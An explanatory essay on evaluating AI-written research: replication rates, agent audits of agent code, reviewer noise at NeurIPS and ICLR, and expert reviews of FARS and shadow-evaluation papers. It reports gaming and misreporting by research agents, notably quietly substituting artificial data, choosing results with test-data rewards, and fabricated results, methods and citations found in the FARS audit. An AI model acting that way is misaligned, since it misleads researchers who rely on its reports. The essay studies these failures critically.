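Judging how well machine-written papers replicate requires a human baseline. The best one comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to study the credibility of social and behavioural research. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The SCORE paper *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The new studies found a statistically significant effect matching the original pattern for 151 claims (55.1%).

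Small samples do not explain the failures. A typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, so nearly all the attempts should have succeeded if every effect had been real and as large as reported. Some weakening of the results is normal, however, because the team replicated only positive results. Journals and authors tend to select results that came out well, partly by luck, and these results tend to be weaker when the study is repeated.

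The rate also depends on what counts as success. The team tried thirteen measures, which gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. Karolinska Institutet's headline, *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026), summarizes the numbers fairly but is a bit too strong, since a claim that fails one attempt might pass another. If half of a set of machine-written claims failed on new data, that would be a poor result, but roughly what people achieved in these fields. The comparison applies less well to machine learning, where testing a method on another data set is often much cheaper than recruiting new participants.

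*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, February 2026) used 39 SCORE claims to test whether agents could carry out replications themselves. Human teams had successfully replicated 20 of the claims and failed to replicate 19. The agent has to extract the claim and method from the paper, search the web for suitable new data, plan and run the analysis, and decide whether the claim holds up. With GPT-5, the agent reached the same verdict as the human team on 30 of the 39 claims (76.9%). Always answering "it replicates" would have matched the human verdict on 20. With o3, the next best model, the agent matched on 26, and a difference of four claims could easily be luck.

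The GPT-5 agent was weak at finding data. Nineteen claims had new data on the web, and the agent found at least one of the right sources for 12 of them, but everything it needed for only three. Nguyen and colleagues then supplied the correct data for the later stages so that early failures would not affect them. The 76.9% therefore measures how well an agent analyses new data that people have already found or collected. The agent also started from human-written code, and its verdicts agreed less often with the human ones when it had to write the code itself. About half the claims came from experiments, and people, not the benchmark's agents, recruited the participants and ran those studies.

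### How a correctly reproduced result can be wrong

Consider the invented paper in which training on images in order from easy to hard raised accuracy from 76% to 78%. Suppose the test set has 10,000 images, and that the agent's sorting script loaded an older copy of the data in which 1,000 of these were still among the training images. The program has partly memorized them and gets 96% right. On the other 9,000 test images it gets 76% right, the same as without the trick. The overall accuracy is

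0.1 × 96% + 0.9 × 76% = 78%

The gain comes entirely from the leak. An independent agent that reruns the code will get 78% and confirm the result. An agent that writes its own code from the paper will probably load the current data, get 76%, and report a mismatch. Someone who reads the code and looks for duplicate images could find the cause in minutes.

Rewriting the code does not help if the fault lies in the data. Suppose 200 people started the training course that appeared to raise wages by $1.80 an hour, but half dropped out and the researchers recorded wages only for those who finished. The finishers earned $1.80 more than a comparison group, while the dropouts, who perhaps had less stable lives to begin with, earned $1.80 less, so the average difference for everyone who started is zero. The data file omits the dropouts, so every agent that analyses it correctly will find a $1.80 difference,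 whether it reuses the original code or writes its own.

| What is wrong | Rerunning the code | Rewriting the code | Collecting new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone typed the result into the script | Same result | Probably a different result | Probably a different result |
| Test images leaked into the training set | Same result | A different result, if the new code keeps the two sets apart | No gain, if the leak does not recur |
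| Dropouts are missing from the data | Same result | Same result | No effect, if the new study follows up dropouts |
| The sample was lucky | Same result | Same result | Usually a smaller effect or none |

Collecting new data is the most powerful check, but it helps only if the second study avoids the first study's mistake. A replication that also loses track of its dropouts would find $1.80 again, and readers would take the match as strong support for the original result.

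### Agents that check machine-written work

Research on agents that reproduce the work of other agents is newer. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) present ReAgent, a system that audits machine-written reports together with their code. They applied it to a public collection of 188 repositories produced by research agents, each meant to contain a report, the code and the results. They had to exclude 92 before the audit, 79 because the data or a trained model was unavailable, ten because the code was missing and three because the report was missing. The researchers call these repositories unverifiable, which does not mean the results are wrong, but nobody could confirm the results in nearly half the collection, however well the reports were written.

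For the other 96, the audit has two parts. One agent lists the claims in the report, finds the code for each, and checks whether that code does what the report describes. It looks for numbers typed into scripts, components that exist but never run, data sets replaced with made-up data, and test labels that are visible during training. Another agent then runs the experiments. It may repair file paths and software settings but not change the method. Each claim that experiments can test is classified as matched, mismatched, blocked or not reproduced.

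Both parts are needed because each misses something. Reading the code does not show whether it produced the reported numbers. Running it may reproduce those numbers even if the code uses a different method from the one reported or leaks test data into training. Shen and colleagues report that combining the two effectively identifies such inconsistencies on a hand-compiled benchmark. They also warn that their error rates apply only to the auditable half of the collection. The excluded repositories could easily be worse, since an agent that failed to preserve its data may have made other mistakes.

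Some developers now publish what such an audit needs. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) comes with five machine-written papers and their plans, code and lists of claims. For outside data, it supplies download instructions and checksums, which show whether a file has changed. The agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote a single script that regenerates every result in its paper. The script saves a checker much work, but running it is only a rerun because the same agent wrote it and carried out the experiments.

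### When the writer and the checker share a model

A checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the author. Two agents that run the same model have learned from the same text, so they tend to make the same assumptions when information is missing. In the study with the numbered political parties, a checker that also assumed 100 meant "Democrat" would have confirmed the wrong result, even without seeing the first agent's work.

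Confirmation can be much less reliable when the checker shares the author's assumptions. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 machine-written papers have a wrong main result, and that a checker confirms 95% of the correct ones, or 760 papers. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the author's, it might also confirm 5% of the wrong ones, or 10 papers, so 1.3% of confirmed papers (10 of 770) would be wrong. If the checker shares many of the author's assumptions and confirms 60% of the wrong ones, or 120 papers, then 13.6% of confirmed papers (120 of 880) would be wrong, about ten times the share. Asking more copies of the same model would help only with errors that vary from one run to the next.

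When Kohler and colleagues had the same agents redo 20 papers, more than 80% of the tables stayed within one letter grade across three runs, but 25% to 32% of the paired coefficients differed by more than 1.96 standard errors. This variation makes it worthwhile to repeat a run.

Developers often use one model family both to do research and to check it. In *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 does the research, and Claude Opus 4.6 repairs the code and criticizes the work. The stronger model will probably catch many of the weaker one's errors, but the two may still share tendencies from similar training. Kohler and colleagues had a related problem when they used GPT-5.4 to decide which errors were the fault of the agents, some of which also ran GPT-5.4. The share of errors attributed to agents changed when a Claude model was the judge.

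A model from another company is a better choice, but it does not guarantee independence. Companies train their models on much of the same public text, so if a paper leaves out a detail, two unrelated models may both fill it in with the most common convention. Kohler and colleagues therefore warn that agreement between agents on a paper's grade does not show that the grade is accurate.

Independence also depends on what the checker sees. An agent with access to the published results can copy them, and one that starts from the original code inherits its bugs. The strongest check would give a different model the question, a description of the method and the raw data, without showing it the results or indicating a preferred outcome. Ideally, the data would come from its original source rather than the first agent's folder. If the data itself is in doubt, someone has to collect more.

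People can also measure how independent the agents' mistakes are. They could plant known errors in a set of papers, much as Brodeur and colleagues used studies with errors they had found earlier, and record which errors each agent misses. If two agents each miss 30% of the errors and their mistakes are unrelated, both should miss about 9% of them. If both miss 25%, the second agent finds only a sixth of what the first one missed.

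## Blind review of machine-written papers

Blind review tests whether specialists would think a machine-written paper worth publishing, while rerunning the study only shows whether its numbers can be reproduced. A developer submits the paper to a conference or workshop, and reviewers judge it alongside papers by people without knowing who or what wrote it. Yamada and colleagues call this perhaps the fairest test of their system's work and compare it to a Turing test. How much an acceptance proves depends on how reliable the reviewers are and how many other papers the developer tried.

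### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured the reliability of its own reviewing. In 2014 the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two committees judge each of them independently. They split the reviewers at random and divided the area chairs by hand, so that both committees covered the necessary expertise. The authors replied to two sets of reviews, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee wanted it. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the results for the 166 papers that completed the process:

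| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 25.9%, and each accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%. If each committee had picked as many papers as it did, but at random, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. The correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.586, compared with 0.55 in 2014 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none).

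*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) reports that one committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, with 99 in common. A paper that the first committee accepted had a 48% chance of being accepted by the second, compared with 14% for a paper it rejected. An acceptance is therefore evidence of something that other reviewers also value, but an accepted paper is still about as likely to be rejected by a second committee as accepted.

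Cortes and Lawrence traced the disagreement to individual opinion. They modelled each score as the sum of three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. On a ten-point scale, the variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for leniency, individual opinion accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Without the correction, the average of three reviewers' scores has a standard error of √((0.24 + 1.27) / 3), or about 0.7 points.

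Real committees seem to be less reliable than this model suggests. Cortes and Lawrence note that the observed correlation of 0.55 is close to the model's 0.50, but the model implies 0.50 for two single reviewers. For averages of three reviewers, it implies about 0.75. The shortfall may arise because reviewers on the same committee read each other's reviews and move closer together, so some of their agreement comes from mutual influence. Huang raises the same problem for ICLR, where the public data contain only the scores after discussion.

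Huang used those data to estimate that two committees would have disagreed 20–25% of the time at ICLR between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. The work is an exploratory preprint by one independent researcher, and its method somewhat overstated reviewers' consistency when checked against the 2021 experiment. Still, there is little sign that NeurIPS is unusual.

Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that this would happen if two committees both chose papers by the number of references. As an imperfect check on whether reviewers had chosen well, they looked up citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers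 and bad at identifying good ones. This may be a little harsh, because the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to see. Still, the result is a reason not to read much into how far above the threshold a machine-written paper scored.

### The AI Scientist at an ICLR workshop

In early 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its university partners submitted three papers written by The AI Scientist to an ICLR workshop. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", covers the limits of deep learning, including ideas that failed. The conference leadership and the workshop organizers had agreed to the test, and an ethics board at the University of British Columbia had approved it. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were machine-written, but not which ones.

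The team gave the system the theme of the workshop and did not edit the papers. But people kept the most promising outputs at each stage and chose which papers to submit. The final three had to fit the topic, be correctly formatted, and have code that ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. Yamada and colleagues argue that the system would have written the same papers without this filtering, but among others and at greater total cost.

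That is good evidence that the system can write such a paper, but it doesn't show how often it does. As part of the filtering, people also checked that the code did what the paper described, which blind reviewers mostly take on trust. Without that check, the workshop might have received a paper whose code did something else, and its reviewers might well have missed it.

One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, where 6 means "weak accept" and 7 "accept". It reported that a method meant to help neural networks generalize had run into unexpected obstacles. Its average of 6.33 put it in the top 45% of submissions, or roughly 19th out of 43, and the workshop accepted about 70%, or about 30 papers. If the workshop's reviewers disagreed as much as those at NeurIPS in 2014, the average had a standard error of about 0.7, and another three reviewers could easily have put the paper below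 6. The other two papers did not reach the acceptance threshold.

The team had decided beforehand to withdraw all three papers whatever the outcome, because researchers had not yet agreed on whether to publish machine-written work alongside other papers. The organizers therefore never carried out the final review that turns scores into a decision. They said they would very likely have accepted the paper, but Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that they could in theory have rejected it. The title is too strong, since nobody formally accepted the paper and the workshop did not publish it.

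Sakana's researchers also reviewed the papers as if for the main conference and concluded that none was good enough. In their later article, they judged that only one of the three met even the workshop's bar. In one of the errors they found, the system credited the LSTM, a well-known type of neural network, to a 2016 work by Goodfellow instead of the 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. Yamada and colleagues write that more serious failures are common for the system, including naive ideas, incorrect implementations and a lack of rigour.

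Three papers are too few to judge the system. If each had had the workshop's average 70% chance of acceptance, at most one would have been accepted 22% of the time, so the result does not show whether the papers were worse than typical submissions or about as good. It is also a poor guide to current systems, because developers have replaced the underlying language models several times since.

### Zochi at ACL

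The main conferences are much harder to get into. In 2025 the company Intology announced that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main proceedings. The conference accepted 1,700 of more than 8,300 submissions there, or about 20% (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025). Intology's *Zochi Achieves Main Conference Acceptance at ACL 2025* (2025) gives the paper's final meta-review score as 4, which the company says put it in the top 8.2% of submissions.

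According to Intology, people supplied only a general research area, and Zochi chose the direction, ran the experiments and wrote the text. But people made the figures, formatted citations and corrected minor errors. Before submission they reviewed the paper internally several times and verified all the results and code, and afterwards they wrote the replies to the reviewers. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* also mentions the human checks and the correspondence with reviewers.

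The checks and replies matter more than the figures and formatting because checks by Intology's staff could have kept false results from reaching ACL, and a skilful reply can change a reviewer's mind. An earlier version of the work had also passed review at an ICLR workshop, so comments from that round may have helped improve it. The acceptance is good evidence of what Zochi and Intology's staff could do together, but weaker evidence for the company's claim that the system had passed peer review "independently".

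The phrase "passed peer review" can also describe a much weaker result. Scientific American reports that another group, the Autoscience Institute, claimed workshop acceptances at ICLR before Sakana's. Sakana AI describes what appears to be the same case without naming the group. It says people wrote the related work section and polished the language, and the papers went to a track for very short papers that aims to be inclusive. The track accepted the papers although the reviewers recommended rejection on average.

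### Undisclosed failures

An AI system can produce a paper cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. Kirgis and colleagues count this among the main weaknesses of blind review as a test of AI systems. If each paper independently has a 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits three has a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of at least one acceptance, and a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance.

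| Chance of acceptance per paper | At least one of 1 | At least one of 3 | At least one of 10 | At least one of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 79% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

If the developer submitted a single paper, the best of these systems is ten times as likely as the worst to have it accepted. If the developer submitted 30, the best is only about 1.3 times as likely to get at least one acceptance, so readers who hear of one acceptance learn almost nothing about which kind of system wrote the paper.

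Noisy reviewing makes this worse. Suppose 26% of the papers that people submit are strong and have a 65% chance of acceptance, while the rest are weak and have an 8% chance. With these invented numbers, two committees would disagree on about 23% of papers, and each would accept half of the papers the other accepted, which roughly matches the NeurIPS results. About 74% of accepted papers would be strong.

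Now suppose that only 5% of an AI system's papers are strong. The same reviewers would accept 11% of them, and only 30% of those accepted would be strong. A developer who submitted ten would have a 68% chance of at least one acceptance, most likely of a weak paper. The reviewers apply the same standard to the AI system's papers as to people's, but an acceptance is weaker evidence of quality because a larger share of the system's papers are weak.

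An acceptance is informative only if the developer discloses how many papers the system wrote, who chose among them and by what criteria, and every submission with its scores, including those to other venues. Readers also need to know what people corrected or checked and who answered the reviewers. Submissions to other venues matter because a developer can keep resubmitting. A paper with a 20% chance at each conference has a 67% chance of getting into at least one of five. Human authors also resubmit. Cortes and Lawrence traced 680 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to where they ended up.

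It is best to fix the number of submissions in advance. Sakana agreed with the organizers to submit three papers, and Yamada and colleagues state that they used no other venue, so readers know that two of the three failed. Intology says it submitted only one paper because it considered that contribution valuable enough, but it does not say how many papers it had to choose from.

Even complete disclosure does not help much if only a few papers were submitted. One acceptance out of three gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the true acceptance rate. To measure a rate of 20% to within 10 points, a developer would need to submit about 60 papers, which few organizers would welcome.

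### Blind panels

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recruiting their own reviewers. Several reviewers can then rate each paper in a fixed set without taking up a conference's time.

*Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind review of papers by a system that writes about AI in medicine. Ten experts, each with more than five years of experience as a first author in the field, assessed 20 papers without knowing who had written them. Some were by the system, and the others were human papers from three established venues, MICCAI, ISBI and BIBM. All addressed the same task, grading diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The experts scored each paper from 1 to 5 on novelty, reproducibility, coherence, clarity and coverage.

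The machine-written papers scored about as well as the human ones on most of these. The clearest gap was in coverage, which includes the range of data sets and comparisons. The machine-written papers averaged 3.44 there, and the human ones 3.68. Wu and colleagues claim in their abstract that the system's papers consistently surpass those from ISBI and BIBM. This claim fits the scores from an automated reviewer better than it fits the panel's ratings, which they describe as broadly in line with all three venues.

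Keeping the experts blind was probably difficult. The human papers were published and had considerable impact, so specialists on the same task may have recognized some and known they weren't the machine's. Those papers had also gone through review and revision, which would tend to favour them. However, the developers ran the study and assembled the set themselves. Because the set was fixed, there were no hidden rejections, but the developers could still have chosen the system's best papers for it.

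The experts' rating for reproducibility is also only an impression if they did not run the code. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their system sometimes designs overly intricate methods and then implements simplified versions, which can depart from the design. A reader who sees only the paper could easily credit the intended method with results that came from the simpler one. Wu and colleagues also say that the system's methods do not yet match the best existing ones.

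Two earlier studies of research ideas showed the difference between a good plan and a good result most clearly. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write ideas and review them blind. The reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than the human experts' ideas but slightly less feasible. In the follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the model's initial advantage disappeared.

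The models in those studies are now old, so the results cannot be used to judge how good machine ideas are today. The findings about reviewers are probably more lasting. The same ideas looked different once somebody had tried them, and reviewers had not predicted this from the written proposals, even though they were specialists with no reason to favour the machine.

### What the same bar leaves out

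The best argument for blind review is that it prevents prejudice. A reviewer who knows that a machine wrote a paper may look harder for faults, or may be impressed that a machine could write it. Kirgis and colleagues, whose graders did know, list this as a weakness of their method. Conference reviewers are also independent of the developer, who chooses neither them nor their criteria, and they can judge open-ended work that can't be scored automatically. A sceptic may therefore find an acceptance at ACL more convincing than a good score on the developer's own test.

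Judging AI-written papers by the same standard as human-written ones is not always fair. An AI system has no career to lose by making up results, so a review procedure that is reasonable for people may be too lenient for machines. Kirgis and colleagues add that a reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question may be unable to tell whether a finding is correct, new and useful. They also say that conferences, which match papers to reviewers automatically, often assign reviewers who are inexperienced or lack expertise in the topic.

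More reviewers would reduce the noise, but they would not find an error that none of them can see in the text. To find such an error, they need the code and logs. A conference can give reviewers anonymized code, but an agent's logs contain hundreds of pages of prompts, tool calls and automatic retries. These make it obvious that the author was a machine, so a reviewer who reads them is no longer blind.

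## Expert assessment with code and logs open

Reviewers who give up blind review to read an agent's code and logs can find things the paper leaves out. *The more you automate, the less you see* gives examples from two systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. Both tended to generate artificial data sets or use only part of the supplied data, without saying so in their papers. They also used rewards computed on the test data to choose which experiments to report, which can make a method look better than it is.

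Two teams have asked experts to judge machine-written papers with the code and logs open. One had 55 reviewers assess 140 papers by the same system. The other gave an agent the research questions from two unpublished papers and had the researchers who wrote those papers grade its attempts.

### A large set without selection

FARS, a system built by the company Analemma, completed 166 papers in its first public run, which lasted 417 hours. Its developers suggested nine AI topics to start from, but 94 of the papers were on other topics. Each paper reports an attempt to test one hypothesis. Analemma published all 166, including weak papers and ones in which the hypothesis failed. This avoids the main problem with reports of conference acceptances, which is that developers can leave out their failures. The papers were still a selected group, though, because one of the system's agents rejected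 weak proposals before any experiment began.

Volunteers reviewed 140 of the papers in March and April 2026, and the other 26 received no reviews. Tang and colleagues analysed 282 reviews. Of the reviewed papers, 45 had one review, 48 had two, and 47 had three. The form used ICLR's 0-to-10 scale, with its threshold of 6, but reviewers were told not to mark a paper down for being short and to treat a well-tested hypothesis that turned out to be false as a real contribution. They had each paper's code, logs and raw outputs, and had to check its claims against them.

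The mean rating was 3.17 and the median was 2. Reviewers gave a 6 in 17.7% of reviews, and nobody gave an 8 or a 10. Sixteen papers, or 11.4%, averaged 6, but 14 of these had only one reviewer. The other two were among the 95 papers with several reviewers, and every reviewer gave them a 6. About 15% of the ratings on those 95 papers were 6s, and if reviewers had given them at random, one or two papers would have received only 6s. The reviews therefore provide very little evidence that any particular FARS paper was good enough to accept.

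Among the papers with a single reviewer, 31% got a 6, twice the rate for the others. The reason is unclear, but reviewers chose which papers to assess, so those picked by only one may have been different. In any case, the 11.4% would almost certainly have been lower if every paper had had three reviewers.

### How far the reviewers agreed

Reviewers gave identical ratings to 28.4% of the 95 papers that had several reviewers. The highest and lowest ratings were 2 points apart for 47.4% of the papers, 4 points apart for 20.0%, and 6 points apart for 4.2% (four papers). The average spread was 2 points, which Tang and colleagues consider similar to the disagreement at leading conferences.

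That comparison is too favourable because FARS reviewers used only the lowest four of the six possible ratings, which left them less room to disagree. If all 282 ratings had been randomly reassigned to the papers, the average spread would have been about 2.3 points. The actual spread was only slightly smaller, so the ratings are a poor guide to which FARS papers are better.

The ratings are much more informative about the set as a whole. With this many reviews, the margin of error on the mean of 3.17 is only about a quarter of a point, although averaging would not remove any harshness or leniency the reviewers shared. Nobody reviewed human-written papers under the same rules, so the study doesn't show how short papers by people would have scored.

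### Why contribution predicted the rating

Reviewers also scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4. Contribution had the strongest correlation with the overall rating, at 0.74, followed by soundness at 0.65 and presentation at 0.45. Presentation scores varied about as much as contribution scores, so presentation's weaker correlation probably does not result from language models writing equally well every time.

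Reviewers more likely treat competent writing as a minimum requirement that earns a paper little credit. Tang and colleagues had a language model sort the reviewers' comments by subject. Reviewers praised the writing about as often in low-scoring reviews (40% of those that gave a 0 or a 2) as in high-scoring ones (36% of those that gave a 6). They praised novelty in 54% of the high-scoring reviews but only 22% of the low-scoring ones.

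Part of the 0.74 correlation probably comes from the design of the form. Whether a paper makes a valuable contribution and whether a conference should accept it are similar questions, and the same person answers both within minutes. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence about what makes a good paper than it seems.

The average scores support the same conclusion without this difficulty. Presentation averaged 2.46, soundness 2.15 and contribution 2.00, and no reviewer gave contribution a 4. Reviewers criticized the experiments in 92.9% of reviews, including every review with a score of 6. The most common complaints were that the agent had tested its idea on too few data sets and that the result might not hold in other settings. The short format explains some of this criticism, but Tang and colleagues concede that several papers did not support even their narrow claims.

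### The integrity audit

The audit asked reviewers to separate integrity violations from ordinary weaknesses. Reporting an average over five runs is a violation if the logs contain only one, because the files contradict the paper. If the agent ran all five but used only one small data set, the experiment is just weak. A misspelled author name in a reference to a real paper is not a violation either.

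Reviewers recorded a violation in 47 of the 282 reviews, affecting 39 papers, or 27.9% of those reviewed. Many more reviews (44.0%) described at least one of the eight kinds of failure, often only as a weakness:

| Kind of failure | Reviews that described it | Of these, reviews that recorded a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Badly designed experiments | 64 | 22 |
| Internal contradictions | 37 | 19 |
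| Empty or misleading language | 31 | 4 |
| Made-up methods or baselines, or code that does something else | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated or untraceable results | 21 | 16 |
| Made-up citations | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 | 3 |
| Spurious novelty | 5 | 1 |

Tang and colleagues report that 20 of 22 reviews treated a made-up method as a violation. This shows how reviewers classify a problem once they have noticed it. Measuring how often they notice one would take a test with planted errors, so the result doesn't support the paper's conclusion that reviewers reliably caught the most serious failures.

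Reviewers also seem to have missed problems or disagreed about them. The papers had two reviews each on average, so if all the reviewers of a paper had reached the same verdict, 39 papers with violations would have produced about 78 reports instead of 47. A concentration of violations in papers with a single reviewer could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Tang and colleagues present one paper, rated 6, 6 and 4, as representative of the better output, but one of its reviewers raised integrity concerns based on the files. Analemma later posted this paper on a preprint server after briefly checking the facts, citations and artifacts itself.

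Reviewers recorded violations much more often when they gave low ratings, in 43.5% of reviews that gave a 0 but only 2.0% of those that gave a 6. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that the weakest papers have the most violations. But a reviewer who finds fabricated numbers will lower the rating, and one who barely looks at the logs will find no reason to. A 6 is therefore not good evidence that a paper's results are genuine.

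### How independent the FARS study was

Analemma ran the study of its own system. It recruited the reviewers, wrote the review standard and analysed the results, and two of the system's creators are among the named reviewers. Tang and colleagues say readers should treat the study as a structured expert analysis, not as independent peer review. The results are not flattering, so the company probably didn't inflate the scores much.

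Reviewers chose their own papers, so they probably knew more about the subjects, but this may also have biased the sample. If they avoided the 26 remaining papers because those papers looked dull or confused, the average for the whole set would be lower than 3.17.

Reviewers reported using a language model in 74.5% of reviews, mostly to polish the wording or summarize. Polishing is harmless, but summaries are more of a concern because a model will tend to repeat the paper's account of its own results, which the audit is meant to check. The study also doesn't show how thoroughly reviewers read the files. The 55 reviewers wrote about five reviews each in just over three weeks, so few of them can have gone through all the logs. Analemma has released the papers and all but six of the reviews, so other researchers can repeat the checks.

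### Asking the people who did the research

In a shadow evaluation, an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors grade the result. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same problem. Kirgis and colleagues introduced the method, using two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026.

The "Personas" paper examines whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The "TabPFN" paper concerns models that make predictions from tables of data, such as medical records. These models can become less accurate when new data differ from the old, and nobody notices until the correct answers arrive. The task was to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has dropped, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

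An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in the open-source program OpenClaw worked on each question. It had web access, $3,000 of model credit and a separate budget for processors. It also had instructions to get automated reviews of its drafts. The original deadline was five days, but the agents' drafts fell short by their own assessment, so the researchers gave them a sixth. They also fixed a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite. The original authors then filled in a NeurIPS review form:

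| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute, who reviewed the Personas attempt, objected to how the agent measured traits. It had trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words typical of it. A model that has learned to use cheerful words will score well on this measure even if nothing else about it has changed. Africa also thought the agent had picked its five main traits arbitrarily.

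Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN attempt. The agent had tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "proof by example". He added that the alarm the agent proposed instead was either an existing method or part of another one.

The agents did some things well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired their own computing environments and wrote complete papers. Both reviewers were impressed with the literature reviews, and Africa also found one agent's result interesting. Earlier research had found that training a model on harmful answers in a narrow area can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent reported that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

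Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs and found no attempt to hide or misrepresent results. In five cases, a helper agent reported something false, but the main agent caught it before the final draft. Both agents dropped attractive claims that their experiments contradicted, so their papers failed for reasons other than dishonesty.

### Five failures in the logs

Kirgis and colleagues used the logs to work out what had gone wrong. Their first explanation is that the agents had poor judgment about what a publishable paper requires. The TabPFN agent ran most of its experiments on data it had altered to imitate real changes. It tested naturally changed data only at the end, to support conclusions it had already reached. A specialist would expect the opposite emphasis, since a useful alarm has to work on real changes.

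The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. The TabPFN agent put its paper through ten rounds of automated review and revision, and each ended in a "weak reject". It kept adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of running the better experiment it needed. Africa noticed the same tendency in the Personas agent, whose hypotheses became narrower and less interesting as it discarded the earlier ones.

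A researcher who is stuck can also go back and start again. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never went back to looking for a new approach. It could have started helper agents that knew nothing about the earlier failures, but it rarely did, although it often used helpers for other work.

Both agents managed their time and money poorly. The Personas agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when its first method gave some encouraging results. Both runs ended with more than half of the model credit unspent, although the agents could check the balance at any time.

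Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which alone would have led the conference to reject them without review. The researchers had also paid for each agent to use a reviewing tool once, but only one of the two agents used it.

These explanations are partly a matter of interpretation. The study's coauthors disagree about whether the second failure shows a lack of creativity or a tendency to get stuck on an early belief. The distinction matters for improving the agents, because starting afresh with a new helper might get an agent unstuck from a belief but would do less for one that has no better ideas.

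### The repeat with a second model

The failures could have come from OpenClaw rather than the model, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. The researchers judged that this agent also ran experiments that were too small, reported a negative finding and produced nothing new. But it did find and use a data set with a real change, which was a clear improvement.

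The second agent made the opposite budgeting mistake and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. It had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing. Kirgis and colleagues count this as the same failure as leaving most of the money unspent. That is reasonable if the problem is poor planning in general, but it is easy to find evidence of a failure defined to include both overspending and underspending.

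The study reports no grade from Nguyen for the second attempt, so the repeat supports the list of failures more than the low score. The repeat also covers only one of the two questions. The model's settings seem to matter too. In earlier trial runs with Opus 4.8, the agent reviewed the literature less thoroughly and wrote even less clearly when extended reasoning was turned off.

### Graders who know the answer

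Africa and Nguyen had answered the same questions themselves, and a grader in this position may mark a paper down for taking a different approach from their own. They also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they coauthored the shadow evaluation study.

In a side comment that he said he would leave out of a real review, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". His team wanted a map of traits that researchers could use to train new personas, but the agent's brief didn't state that goal explicitly. The agent found that the signals it tested didn't work, and Nguyen wrote that this matched his own experience. A newcomer to the field might have learned something from that negative result, but Nguyen already knew it.

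Knowing the subject well also made the reviews more accurate. Nguyen recognized that the proposed alarm resembled two published methods, which a reviewer from a neighbouring field could easily have missed. Most of the criticisms don't depend on anyone's preferred approach. For example, counting cheerful words is a poor test of cheerfulness, and failing with a few signals doesn't show that every signal will fail.

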